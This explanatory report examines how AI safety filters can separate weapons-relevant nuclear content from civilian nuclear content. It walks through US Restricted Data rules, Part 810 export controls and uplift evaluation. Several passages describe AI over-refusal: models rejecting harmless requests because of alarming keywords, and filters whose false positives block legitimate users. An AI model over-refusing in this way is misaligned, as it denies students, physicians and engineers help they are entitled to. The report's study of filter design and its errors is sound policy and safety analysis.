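# Separating Weapons-Relevant from Civilian Nuclear Content in AI Safeguards

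## What does a nuclear content filter have to tell apart?

AI developers want their general-purpose models to refuse to help with nuclear weapons but still answer questions about power reactors, nuclear medicine and physics. One tool for this is a filter, an AI system that labels or blocks conversations based on their content. Civilian and military nuclear technology share much of their physics, so a filter cannot sort conversations by subject alone. Its builders also cannot simply copy the US government's existing rules on nuclear information, because those rules serve other purposes. Some keep information secret, and others control what leaves the country.

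Suppose a model receives three questions. An engineering student asks why a reactor's power holds steady instead of climbing. A hospital physicist asks how producers obtain molybdenum-99 from uranium irradiated in a reactor. Molybdenum-99 decays into the isotope hospitals use most in diagnostic scans. A third person asks for help getting material for a bomb. Neutrons and enriched uranium could come up in all three conversations, and the physicist and the would-be bomb maker might both ask about separating one substance from another in irradiated uranium.

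### The physics they share

Weapons-relevant and civilian nuclear content both start with fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus into smaller nuclei. The Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Nuclear Fission* credits the discovery to Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in 1938, and notes that researchers now use fission in basic science, medicine, defense and energy. A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons, causing a chain reaction.

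A reactor keeps a chain reaction going at a controlled rate, usually to make heat for generating electricity. Operators slow the reaction down or speed it up with rods that absorb neutrons. This answers most of the student's question, and the Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory, explains it publicly in *Nuclear Energy 101*.

The usual reactor fuel is uranium, but only one variety of it, U-235, sustains a chain reaction well. According to *What is a Chain Reaction?*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), U-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and a typical power plant needs fuel with about 5%. Enrichment raises that share. Further enrichment yields highly enriched uranium, which the NRC's *Special Nuclear Material* describes as the primary ingredient of some nuclear explosive designs. The word "enrichment" therefore covers both an ordinary step in making reactor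 fuel and a route to weapons material.

Reprocessing chemically extracts useful material, above all plutonium, from used reactor fuel. Plutonium forms inside reactors that run on uranium, and it can be the main ingredient of a weapon. Reprocessing also has a civilian purpose. Argonne National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, studies fuel recycling partly to reduce nuclear waste.

US law defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium-233 (another variety that reactors can produce), and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or U-235. The definition sets no minimum enrichment, so the fuel of an ordinary power station falls into the same legal category as the core ingredient of a bomb. The NRC requires facilities that hold such material to protect it against loss and theft. Guards, accountants and licensing lawyers at a fuel plant have good reason to ask a model about special nuclear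 material, and a filter that reacted to the phrase would hinder all of them.

Medical isotope production is closer to sensitive nuclear processes than one might expect. *Generally authorized activities*, an export rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives advance permission for work abroad on extracting the medical isotope molybdenum-99 from irradiated enriched uranium, provided that the work neither recovers the uranium nor uses significant components relevant to reprocessing spent fuel. These conditions imply that medical isotope production and reprocessing have something in common.

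Much civilian nuclear work has little to do with weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says that almost all countries use nuclear applications, in health, food, water and industry as well as energy, and that only a few of these activities involve material that someone could divert to weapons. A filter should easily recognize a question about radiotherapy doses as civilian. Most hard cases fall in a gray zone of subjects that have large civilian uses but also bear on making weapons material or analyzing weapons.

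### One department on both sides

In the United States, the Energy Department does both civilian and weapons-related nuclear work. It funds research on fission and new reactor designs, and it contains the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress established in 2000, according to the NNSA's *Missions*. The NNSA maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, provides reactors for the Navy, and prepares for nuclear terrorism. Its nonproliferation work aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and, according to an NNSA overview, the spread of the knowledge needed to make them.

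According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, the NNSA leads the US government's safety testing of the most advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. That makes it an obvious place for an AI company to ask what a weapons-related conversation looks like. But a clumsy filter would also obstruct the department's own reactor engineers and fuel chemists, so the department has its own reasons to want civilian questions answered.

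### How a filter goes wrong

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a nuclear filter with the NNSA. The company compares it to an email spam filter, software that labels each item. Like a spam filter, it can let a harmful conversation pass or flag a harmless one.

The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that the filter flags. If the filter flags 180 of 200 harmful conversations, the detection rate is 90%. The other 20 are misses, which are a gap in security. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the filter flags as harmful, which is a nuisance to honest users. The two kinds of error are easy to mix up. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described benign conversations mislabeled as harmful in a test of Anthropic's filter, and was corrected to say that 5.2% of the harmful conversations had passed as benign.

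A filter's detection rate and false-positive rate mean little without each other. A filter that flags everything, for example, has a perfect detection rate. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes the equivalent for a whole model, which is useless because it rejects every prompt, harmful or harmless.

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses legitimate questions or gives degraded answers to them. It overlaps with false positives, but the two are not the same. If a filter only marks conversations for later review, a false positive takes some of a reviewer's time, but the user still gets an answer. If the filter blocks, the user gets nothing. Safety training can also make a model over-refuse questions that contain certain words, even with no filter attached.

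Research on over-refusal mostly concerns models that are wary of harmless requests because of how they are worded. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program but resembles a question about killing an animal. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from 250 safe prompts written by hand. As *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) recounts, they identified a main cause of false refusals: models had learned to react to particular words instead of to what the user wanted.

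Many harmless nuclear questions use words that sound alarming. Engineers call a reactor "critical" when its chain reaction sustains itself at a steady rate, which is normal operation. A model can resolve this kind of ambiguity by reading the whole sentence, just as it can tell that a programmer asking how to kill a Python process isn't asking about violence. A question about separating materials in irradiated fuel is harder because it may involve some of the same chemistry as weapons work, and careful reading doesn't remove that overlap. The model then has to consider how specific the request is, what the rest of the conversation is about, and what the answer would let somebody do.

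The hospital physicist could mention the hospital, but a filter cannot verify this from the text alone, and stating credentials may not help. The 2026 legal study found that some prompts invoking legal authority made small models refuse more often, and it cites a similar finding about explicit authorization in cybersecurity. Both results concern models' own refusals in other fields, so they are at most weak evidence of how a nuclear filter would behave.

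### Secret, controlled, or helpful to a weapon builder

People discussing nuclear filters often conflate three categories: what is secret, what may not be exported without permission, and what would help someone build a weapon. The categories overlap, but each excludes some things that another includes.

The Energy Department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, govern the secrecy of nuclear information, including the main legal category, Restricted Data. When officials decide whether new information should be secret, they consider whether it would significantly assist potential adversaries or terrorists, expose US weapons to countermeasures, or damage foreign relations, and whether the public would benefit from knowing it. Usefulness for building a weapon is thus one consideration among several. For example, the rules presume that specific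 deployments of US nuclear weapons are secret. A list of them would be useful to a hostile military planner but of almost no use to someone trying to make a bomb. The rules also presume that basic science, medicine and most information about civilian power reactors are unclassified.

Some unclassified nuclear information is still subject to export controls. A separate set of Energy Department rules, Part 810, controls the transfer of nuclear technology and assistance to foreign countries and foreign nationals, while NRC rules cover exports of equipment and materials. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists commercial reactor design among the controlled technologies, along with enrichment and reprocessing. Whether Part 810 applies depends partly on who receives the information. An American company can share reactor operating data with an American in the United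 States without falling under Part 810. Sharing the same data with a Canadian citizen who is not a US permanent resident is a controlled transfer, but the rules authorize it in advance and require the company to file a report. For the most sensitive technologies, such as enrichment, the company needs specific permission whatever the destination country.

Part 810 excludes publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, so it does not cover the student's question. The department cautions, however, that an interpretation or analysis of public information may fall under the rules if the analysis is not itself public. The larger difficulty for a filter is that, under export control, identical questions can have different legal answers depending on citizenship, residence and destination, which a conversation may not reveal.

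For an AI developer, the most important boundary is the one around real help toward a weapon, and no list defines it. Researchers usually approach it through the idea of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the increase a model provides in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, beyond what public tools such as search engines already provide. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) On this definition, a model that repeats an encyclopedia entry gives no uplift, but one that combines scattered public facts into a coherent plan might give a lot.

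The definition is sensible, but applying it requires deciding who counts as a user, what they could do without the model, what counts as an attack, and how large an improvement matters. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had to make these decisions before measuring anything. For the nuclear part of their experiment, they chose participants who had taken no more than two courses in nuclear science. The scenario covered acquiring resources, transporting them and crossing a border, with no separate step for producing or assembling a weapon. Of the four kinds of weapon, they confirmed material uplift only for radiological ones, which do harm through radiation or contamination rather than a nuclear explosion.

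Those choices are defensible, and the finding is somewhat reassuring. But it does not show how much the same model would help a trained engineer in a state weapons program, who starts with far more knowledge and asks different questions. The line may fall elsewhere for a different user or task.

The law defines what is secret and what is export-controlled, though these definitions may be hard to apply, but people have to judge what would help someone build a weapon. A filter trained only to recognize official secrets could miss a well-organized tutorial made from published material. One trained to block everything on the export-control list would block a great deal of ordinary reactor engineering, including material the government itself publishes. The developer needs to filter content by whether it would help someone build a weapon, but has less official guidance on this than on secrecy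 or export control.

### Two words to watch

"Classifier" and "classification" each have two meanings in this subject, which can mislead a newcomer. AI engineers call a filter a "classifier" because it sorts text into classes. In the Energy Department's rules, a Derivative Classifier is a person trained to decide whether a document contains classified information. "Filter" is therefore a clearer word for the program, and "classification" is best kept for the government's act of making information secret.

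AI companies use "safeguards" for the measures that keep their models from doing harm, including filters. In nuclear policy, the word has long meant the technical measures the IAEA uses to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. These include on-site inspections and detailed accounting of the material, according to the Department of Energy. IAEA safeguards track physical material through plants and storage sites, while a filter on an AI model deals only with text. Even a complete check of a country's plutonium would not show what its engineers had asked a chatbot.

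## How does US law decide which nuclear information is secret?

Congress created a separate category for nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It revised the definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which still applies as amended. Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or moved into another category.

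That exclusion is important for civilian nuclear power. A commercial power station uses special nuclear material to produce energy, so information about how it runs falls within the definition's three subjects. Engineers can discuss that information freely, and textbooks can include it, only because the government has declassified it.

Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the working boundary. The Energy Department issued it in 1997 and revised it in 2018, after changes in legislation and policy had made parts of it outdated. Because the Act gives the department government-wide authority over Restricted Data, a naval officer, an NRC inspector and a contractor at a weapons laboratory all work under the same rules. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can even classify information as Restricted Data when a private person generated it without a government contract.

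### Secret before anyone decides

Most other US government secrets are National Security Information, which presidents regulate by executive order. This information becomes secret when an official determines that it needs protection, so a diplomat's notes on a meeting are not secret merely because of their topic.

Restricted Data starts from the opposite default. Under the definitions in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, new information that fits the Act's definition counts as Restricted Data until the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether it should. Lawyers often call such information "born secret". A physicist at a weapons laboratory who works out a new result about how a warhead behaves must protect it at once, before any official has seen it.

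Restricted Data is also harder to declassify than National Security Information. Some National Security Information becomes public automatically on a set date or after a set event, but Restricted Data stays secret until an authorized official acts to release it. A leak does not declassify it, although the Energy Department will consider doing so if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. If the government refuses a request to declassify a document, the requester can appeal to an interagency panel over the National Security Information in it, but the final appeal over Restricted Data stays inside the Energy Department.

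The presumption of secrecy holds only until the Director decides. The Director first checks that none of the prohibitions in Part 1045 applies, then looks at two lists of presumptions, and then weighs seven criteria.

### What officials may not keep secret

Officials may not classify information as Restricted Data to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not withhold information that does not need protection for national security or nonproliferation reasons, or information that bears solely on the environment or on the health and safety of workers and the public. They may not set an improper level of secrecy to limit who can read something. These prohibitions cover decisions to keep information secret as well as the original decision to make it secret.

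The word "solely" limits the prohibition on making health and environmental information secret. Suppose a plant that once made weapons material has contaminated the groundwater beneath it. The department could not make the neighbors' exposure figures secret if they concerned health alone. But if a measurement also revealed secret information about the plant's output, it would not bear solely on health, and the prohibition would not determine whether the department could make it secret.

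Anyone who knowingly, willfully or negligently causes information to be misclassified faces sanctions ranging from a reprimand to criminal penalties. Part 1045 also encourages people with access to classified information to challenge classifications they think are improper, gives agencies 60 days to make an initial response, and forbids retaliation. These checks mostly depend on insiders. Members of the public can propose that the department declassify something, but they can rarely prove that a document they cannot read was classified for an improper reason.

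### Two lists of starting points

Part 1045 lists six areas that officials presume to be Restricted Data and fourteen that they presume to be unclassified. Most of the six are closely related to an area on the unclassified list. The table shows the two lists side by side, omitting some of the unclassified areas.

| Subject | Presumed secret | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, including those of retired weapons | Generic effects of nuclear weapons |
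| Science and materials | Material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful for designing or analyzing weapons | Basic science, engineering and medicine; properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds under standard conditions |
| Weapon security and safety | Vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorized use | The fact that weapons have certain safety features |
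| Military use | Logistics and operational performance, such as specific deployments, yields and capabilities | The fact, time, place and approximate yield of US nuclear tests |
| Making nuclear material | Details of the critical steps or components in production processes | General descriptions of production processes and the theory of how they operate |
| Reactors | Features of military reactors, especially naval ones, that civilian power reactors neither share nor require | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except uranium enrichment technology |

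The open list also includes uranium and thorium ores, the types of waste from weapons production, and magnetic confinement fusion, which uses magnetic fields to hold the hot fuel in an experimental fusion reactor. Reprocessing technology is also on the list, even though it can be used to obtain plutonium, as long as the information does not reveal classified production rates or inventories.

The boundary between secret and public information depends on the subject. For production processes, it depends on how detailed the information is. For reactors, it depends on whether civilian plants share or need the feature. For material properties, officials consider the physical conditions and whether the data has much use outside weapons work.

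Both lists set presumptions that can be overridden in particular cases. In the eCFR text, the areas are "generally" secret or unclassified, which means as a rule but not necessarily in every case. Anyone arguing for a different result has to explain why the case departs from the presumption. For example, a new finding about civilian reactors is presumed unclassified, but the Director could still decide that it is Restricted Data.

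### Seven criteria and a rule about doubt

For new information to become Restricted Data, it has to fall within the Act's definition, and officials must reasonably expect its unauthorized release to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". Subject matter alone is not enough. To judge the risk, the Director considers:

- whether the information is so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that making it secret would damage the credibility of the system;
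- whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise put a US weapon at risk;
- whether it would hinder nonproliferation by significantly helping potential adversaries acquire or improve nuclear weapons, produce material for them, or put nuclear energy to other military uses;
- whether it would help terrorists develop a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear materials, or use special nuclear material in an attack;
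- whether publication would harm US foreign relations;
- whether publication would benefit the public, including through education, public discussion and economic growth;
- whether publication would help a government program by cutting its costs or making it more acceptable to the public.

Part 1045 gives no weights or formula for combining these criteria. Help to an adversary counts against publication only if it is significant, but the criterion on terrorists has no such qualifier. Read literally, this means a smaller amount of help to a terrorist group would count. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this matters in practice, because the Director weighs everything together.

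The Director also has to weigh benefits unrelated to weapons, and might leave a fact unclassified even if it would give an adversary some help, because students, doctors or reactor operators need it. The developer of an AI filter faces a similar trade-off but decides about a particular conversation, while the Director's decision about a piece of information applies to every possible reader.

If there is still significant doubt about the need for secrecy after this weighing, the Director cannot classify the information. This means anyone who favors secrecy has to justify it, though the rule leaves room for judgment because Part 1045 does not define "significant".

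This rule and the principle that nuclear information is born secret apply at different times. People treat the information as secret while a decision is pending, and the Director then resolves significant doubt in favor of openness. A filter builder who wants to copy the government's approach to uncertainty would have to choose between the two rules, which give opposite answers in borderline cases.

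The government applies the same criteria when it considers releasing existing Restricted Data. A different official, the head of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, makes that decision and also hears the final appeals.

### Levels, and a misleading name

If the Director decides that information is Restricted Data, he or she also gives it one of three levels according to the damage that disclosure could do:

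- **Confidential** means that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security.
- **Secret** means that it could cause serious damage to national security.
- **Top Secret** means that the information is vital to national security and that disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage.

At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the harm. "Undue risk" is also the threshold for information to become Restricted Data, so Confidential is the lowest level Restricted Data can have.

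Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move information out of Restricted Data and into this category if it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and the protections for National Security Information would be adequate. Facts about where weapons are and how they perform fit this category better than facts about how to make them. The information is still classified at one of the same three levels and has no automatic release date. The departments can also move it back to Restricted Data.

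When intelligence work requires it, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can similarly move some information about other countries' nuclear programs into a category called Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. Intelligence analysts can then handle it under rules closer to those for their other secrets. If the Energy Department later declassifies comparable US information, the foreign information leaves the category too.

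### From a decision to a label on a document

Because the Director cannot read every document about nuclear weapons, the Office of Classification records decisions in classification guides, which state topic by topic whether specific information is secret and, if so, at what level and in which category. A guide usually covers a particular system, project or program. The office writes some guides itself and develops others with agencies such as the Defense Department, the NRC and NASA.

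Derivative classifiers apply the guides. They may work for the government or a contractor, and may judge documents only in subjects where they have expertise. They repeat their training every two years. An agency must designate each of them in writing, by name or position, unless they are Defense Department military or civilian staff.

When an engineer at a weapons laboratory writes a report, they protect it at the highest level its contents might require until a derivative classifier reviews it. The classifier compares the contents with the applicable guide, or with an earlier document whose paragraphs carry their own secrecy markings. If the report contains Restricted Data, the classifier marks its level, adds a warning about sanctions for disclosure, and records their identity and the guide or document used. The classifier also has to consider combinations, because a combination of unclassified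 facts can itself be classified.

The Director has already weighed public benefit against risk and put the resulting decisions in writing. The derivative classifier only has to match a document to those decisions. This can still take expert judgment, because a report may describe a secret indirectly or in unfamiliar terms.

If no guide covers the information, the classifier must send the question to an agency official who manages Restricted Data. If that official finds no guidance either, the question goes to the Director, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the Director makes a new decision and must report it within 90 days of receiving the document. Meanwhile, the agency protects the document as at least Secret. The new decision can then go into a guide for other classifiers to use.

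Derivative classifiers have more power to add secrecy than to remove it. They can classify a document or raise its level. They can lower the level only on the basis of a guide or bulletin, and they cannot declassify anything unless the Energy Department, or in some cases the Defense Department, has given them that authority. Before an author publishes a document that may contain Restricted Data, the Energy Department's Office of Classification, or an official the department has authorized, must review it, because a derivative classifier's approval is not enough.

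The public can read Part 1045 but generally cannot read the guides. The eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* requires agency heads to limit even unclassified guides to people with a need to know. The department publishes its responses to declassification requests, with secret passages removed, in an online collection called OpenNet. Parts of a guide could become public this way if someone requested it, but the most informative topics would be redacted. An AI company without access to the guides therefore knows the broad presumptions and the Director's criteria, but not most of the specific decisions that derivative classifiers use.

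Guides also change. The department must review every guide that contains nuclear secrets at least once every five years and declassify information that no longer meets the criteria. Other agencies must check their own guides against the department's on the same schedule. Two derivative classifiers could therefore correctly reach different answers about identical documents a few years apart.

### Did the rules change in July 2026?

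On July 9, 2026, the online copy of Part 1045 carried a notice that the part had changed in the previous two weeks, but the notice did not identify the change. The likely explanation is a rule that would have given Part 1045 an expiry date. The department withdrew that rule before it took effect.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing several agencies to add expiry dates to many energy regulations. In response, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on May 29, would have added such dates to 28 parts of the federal code. Most of them would have expired after one year. The department gave seven parts, including Part 1045, five years because it said they affect its ability to protect personnel, facilities, materials and information. The rule would have left Part 1045's criteria, prohibitions and presumptions unchanged, adding only Section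 1045.226, under which the part would expire on July 13, 2031 unless the Secretary extended it.

The department used a procedure for uncontroversial rules, so the change would take effect on July 13, 2026 unless it drew significant objections. It did draw such objections, and state attorneys general argued in a letter on the website of the California Attorney General (2026) that the department had not shown good cause for using this procedure. The department withdrew the rule on July 9, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

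On July 13, the section list in the Code of Federal Regulations still ended at 1045.225, so the expiry section had not been added. The amendment notes in the July 9 text also list nothing later than November 2023. Judging from these dates, the notice probably reflected the pending rule or its withdrawal, though something else may have triggered it.

The department had published an identical proposal alongside the withdrawn rule, and that proposal was still pending after the withdrawal. If the department adopts it, the Secretary would have to renew Part 1045 at least every five years. A lapse would remove the published criteria and the rule about doubt, which are much of what an outsider can know about how the department decides. Nuclear secrets would not become public, because the Act itself defines Restricted Data.

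### Four examples

The presumptions are a starting point for deciding whether information on many nuclear subjects is classified, but they do not replace a classification guide or a decision by the Director. Export controls may still apply to unclassified information.

Suppose a hospital physicist asks how molybdenum-99 decays and how doctors use the product in scans. This information is presumed unclassified because medicine and basic physics are both on the open list. The same presumption applies to how a civilian reactor produces the isotope, because the list also covers civilian reactors and reactor products that do not reveal classified production rates or inventories. The use of uranium in the process does not by itself make the information secret.

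A student doing a reactor physics exercise has to explain why the power of an idealized civilian reactor stays steady. The exercise concerns the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, a subject included in the Act's definition, but theoretical physics and civilian power reactors are presumptively unclassified. The exercise could involve classified information if the student replaced the idealized values with the characteristics of an actual military reactor, even though the equations would be the same.

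Officials presume that a naval reactor feature is Restricted Data if civilian power reactors neither share it nor need it. Naval reactors and power stations both rely on a controlled chain reaction, and the features they have in common are not presumed secret, despite the military setting. The NNSA's Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors, rather than the Office of Classification, handles refusals to release naval propulsion information. A filter aimed at bomb making could reasonably give some naval reactor features less attention than the secrecy rules do.

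A general description of how a nuclear material production process works, including the theory behind it, is presumptively unclassified, while details of its critical steps or components are presumptively Restricted Data. An encyclopedia article would probably be unclassified and an engineering manual would probably be restricted, but many documents lie between them, and Part 1045 does not specify how much detail makes a description secret. A derivative classifier would consult a classification guide. An AI company without the guide would have to draw its own line. For uranium enrichment, it could not rely on the presumption that civilian fuel-cycle information is unclassified, because that presumption excludes enrichment technology.

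## Where do enrichment, reprocessing and reactor simulation fall?

Classification guides record what is secret, including some information that would be of little use to a bomb maker, and they leave out unclassified technology that would be of considerable use. An AI company therefore could not get a list of dangerous subjects from the guides, even if it could read them all. The table gives one subject for each combination of secrecy and usefulness. The rows follow the presumptions in Part 1045, but the columns are a matter of judgment.

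| | Useful for making a weapon | Of little use for making a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed secret | Detailed designs of nuclear explosives | Where the US deploys particular weapons |
| Presumed unclassified | Reprocessing technology | Nuclear medicine |

A filter that copied the secrecy rules would handle explosive designs and nuclear medicine correctly. But it might block a historian's question about missile bases and let through detailed help with extracting plutonium.

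Congress has recognized that unclassified information can be dangerous. In 1982 it told the Energy Department to restrict some unclassified government information about nuclear defense work. The resulting rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, define "essential technology-related information" as technical information whose unauthorized release could significantly increase the likelihood that someone illegally produces a nuclear weapon.

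The mismatch is most troublesome in three gray zones: enrichment, reprocessing and reactor simulation. All three have many civilian users.

### Enrichment

Utilities buy enrichment as a service, fuel companies plan deliveries around it, regulators inspect the plants, and students ask how it works. Enrichment raises proliferation concerns because the same technology can produce weapons material.

Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations excludes enrichment technology from one open category, but this does not make all information about enrichment presumptively secret. General descriptions are presumptively open, while information about critical steps is presumptively secret. Part 1045 has no presumption either way for information that is more specific than a general description but does not concern a critical step.

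The export rules are simpler and stricter, because a company needs specific permission to send enrichment technology to any country. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the notice that overhauled Part 810, states that approval depends on written nonproliferation assurances from the recipient's government.

Part 810 also has a category called sensitive nuclear technology. It covers information that is neither public nor Restricted Data and is "important" to designing, building, running or maintaining a plant for enrichment, reprocessing or making heavy water, which some reactors use. The Department of Energy says in its FAQ that it judges importance partly by what the receiving country already knows and has. The same fact could therefore be important for a country with no enrichment industry but not for one that has run plants for decades.

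This is close to uplift, which also measures help against what the recipient could do without it. The department can make the comparison because it knows which country will receive the information and consults technical experts, lawyers and the State Department, whereas a filter usually has only the conversation. The finding has limited effect, because every transfer of enrichment technology needs specific permission whether or not the department considers it important.

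### Reprocessing

Chemists, waste planners and fuel companies all have reason to discuss reprocessing in detail. The proliferation concern is the plutonium it yields.

Secrecy rules are of little help to a filter here. Reprocessing technology is presumed to be unclassified, with an exception for classified production rates and inventories. That exception protects only facts about how much material the government has made or holds, not the chemistry as such.

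Two presumptions in Part 1045 are in some tension, because the presumption of secrecy for critical steps in "nuclear material production processes" could also apply to parts of reprocessing. The regulation does not specify which presumption prevails when both apply. The classification guides may settle this, but outsiders cannot check.

Part 810 controls exports of reprocessing technology as strictly as exports of enrichment technology, although enrichment is more secret. For a filter concerned with weapons material, the export rules are a more useful guide than the secrecy rules because they reflect what the technology can produce.

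Whether Part 810 controls work with used fuel depends largely on the work's connection to reprocessing. Laboratory examination of how used fuel behaved in the reactor is controlled if it is part of a reprocessing program, but generally not otherwise. Storing used fuel, transporting it and preparing it for disposal are also outside Part 810 as long as the work is unrelated to separating special nuclear material.

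Part 810 treats the production of medical isotopes similarly. It does not apply if the process uses no special nuclear material, and it authorizes some other molybdenum-99 work in advance. A hospital physicist's question about separation could therefore concern an exempt, authorized or tightly controlled process, depending on the facility, and the physicist may not think to mention which.

### Reactor simulation

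Engineers simulate reactors to design them, check their safety and plan their fuel. Regulators repeat some of the calculations, and students learn on simplified versions. Nuclear engineers call the simulation programs "codes", but the term doesn't imply secrecy.

The physics behind reactor simulation is public. But a simulation can help estimate how much plutonium a reactor would produce, and some of the same physics applies to weapons. The secrecy rules mainly restrict data, such as the properties of materials in a nuclear explosion or the features of military reactors. So a program could be unclassified while some of the inputs a weapons laboratory gives it are secret.

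Export controls can apply to the program itself. Part 810 defines technical data to include algorithms, computational methods and computer codes that can directly or indirectly affect the production of special nuclear material. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) lists the use of computer codes as a form of technology transfer. A company may need permission to give a foreign engineer working software even when the equations behind it are in textbooks.

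Whether a code is controlled depends partly on how its owner distributes it. The 2016 guidance gives no example involving software, but it treats information as public if people can get it freely, and as nonpublic if it comes only from a seller and buyers cannot share it without permission. By that reasoning, a code that anyone can download is exempt, but one with similar physics that is licensed only to approved users may not be. If it is not exempt, its distributor has to consider the user's citizenship and country.

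Universities do much of the simulation work, and whether the rules apply to it depends mainly on whether they can publish it. The department's FAQ gives the example of a university that models a new reactor design with a foreign-owned corporation and will make all the results public. The department calls this fundamental research, which Part 810 exempts. If the corporation could review the results and remove trade secrets before publication, the same simulation would be subject to the rules.

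Before the 2015 revision, a group of university export-control officers argued that this exemption did not adequately protect applied research. The department kept its wording, which covers "basic and applied research" whose results scientists ordinarily publish. But it also explained that applied research can go beyond theory toward particular reactors, and that such work is not generally authorized, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. Based on the FAQ, the department seems to give most weight to publication, at least in clear cases.

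Most requests about reactor simulation should be easy for a filter to allow. A student who wants help debugging a textbook exercise, for example, presents little risk. The harder requests, which a filter can't identify from the word "simulation" alone, involve realistic models of systems meant to make weapons material, or data with few uses outside weapons work.

### What Part 810 controls

Part 810 implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids people from helping to produce special nuclear material abroad without authorization. Its list of controlled activities includes processing uranium and plutonium, making fuel, enrichment, reactors, heavy water and reprocessing. Weapon design is not on the list, and the rules cover only unclassified technology, so they are more useful for thinking about weapons material than about the weapon itself.

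Ordinary power reactors are covered because they produce plutonium. In the rulemaking, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the department to limit the controls to technology especially designed for making or processing special nuclear material, such as enrichment and reprocessing. That would have exempted light water reactors, the usual kind of power reactor. The department refused because such reactors "do directly produce plutonium", even though their main purpose is to generate power.

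Companies also argued that foreign vendors already sold light water technology freely, so the controls hurt American firms without slowing proliferation. The department replied that it already considers whether comparable help is available elsewhere when it decides on individual applications. It declined to create a list of widely available technologies, saying that the Secretary's findings concern destinations, not technologies. Part 810 contains no such list, which an AI company might have used to identify reactor topics of little concern.

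The reasoning on power reactors makes sense for exports, because a license only delays a legitimate sale, but it would be a poor basis for a filter. A model that blocked everything with some connection to plutonium production would block most questions about nuclear power.

Whether Part 810 applies can also depend on small technical differences. The rules cover the steam generator in a pressurized water reactor, which belongs to the nuclear part of the plant, but not the turbine generator that makes electricity. A keyword filter would have difficulty telling them apart. The rules also exclude uranium mining and milling, switchyard equipment and electricity transmission, which are among the safest subjects for a filter to ignore.

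The controls can apply to a transfer of any amount of technology. The department looks at what a company would transfer, how significant it is to producing special nuclear material, who would use it and where, and whether the help is a single transfer or continues over time. A filter could look at similar facts, but a conversation often doesn't reveal who would use the information or where.

### The suppliers' lists

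The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that coordinate their nuclear export controls, maintains two sets of guidelines with lists of controlled items. One covers nuclear transfers. The other covers dual-use equipment, materials, software and related technology, meaning items with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

The United States adheres to both sets and applies them through several agencies. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Nexus*, the NNSA oversees assistance to foreign nuclear programs, the NRC oversees nuclear equipment and materials, and the Commerce Department oversees dual-use items. An exporter might therefore deal with the NRC over a reactor component and with the NNSA over instructions for using it.

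The 2015 revision of Part 810 took several definitions from the group's guidelines, but the American rule is broader in at least one respect. Companies asked the department to define technology as information required for the development, production *and* use of a facility or piece of equipment, which they said matched the group's wording. The department kept "or", so information required for any one of the three qualifies. An operating manual can count even if it doesn't explain how to build the equipment.

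The guidelines are public, so an AI company can consult them more easily than a classification guide. A developer can use a list of equipment to identify sensitive subject areas, but not to determine which questions about a listed item are dangerous. A customs broker asking whether a shipment needs a license might name the same item as someone trying to build a secret plant.

### Controls on unclassified government information

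Congress created the category of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information in 1982. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), Congress was worried about terrorist attacks on government nuclear programs, and partly about how much useful information had become available. Some sensitive information could not be classified for legal or operational reasons, so Congress added a weaker control.

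Part 1017 sets five conditions. The information must belong to the government or come from its work, concern nuclear defense programs, and fall into one of three subject areas: the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security of facilities and material, and nuclear weapon information that was once Restricted Data. Officials must reasonably expect its release to do significant harm by making illegal weapon production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely. The information must also not fall under an exemption, such as those for basic science and personal health information.

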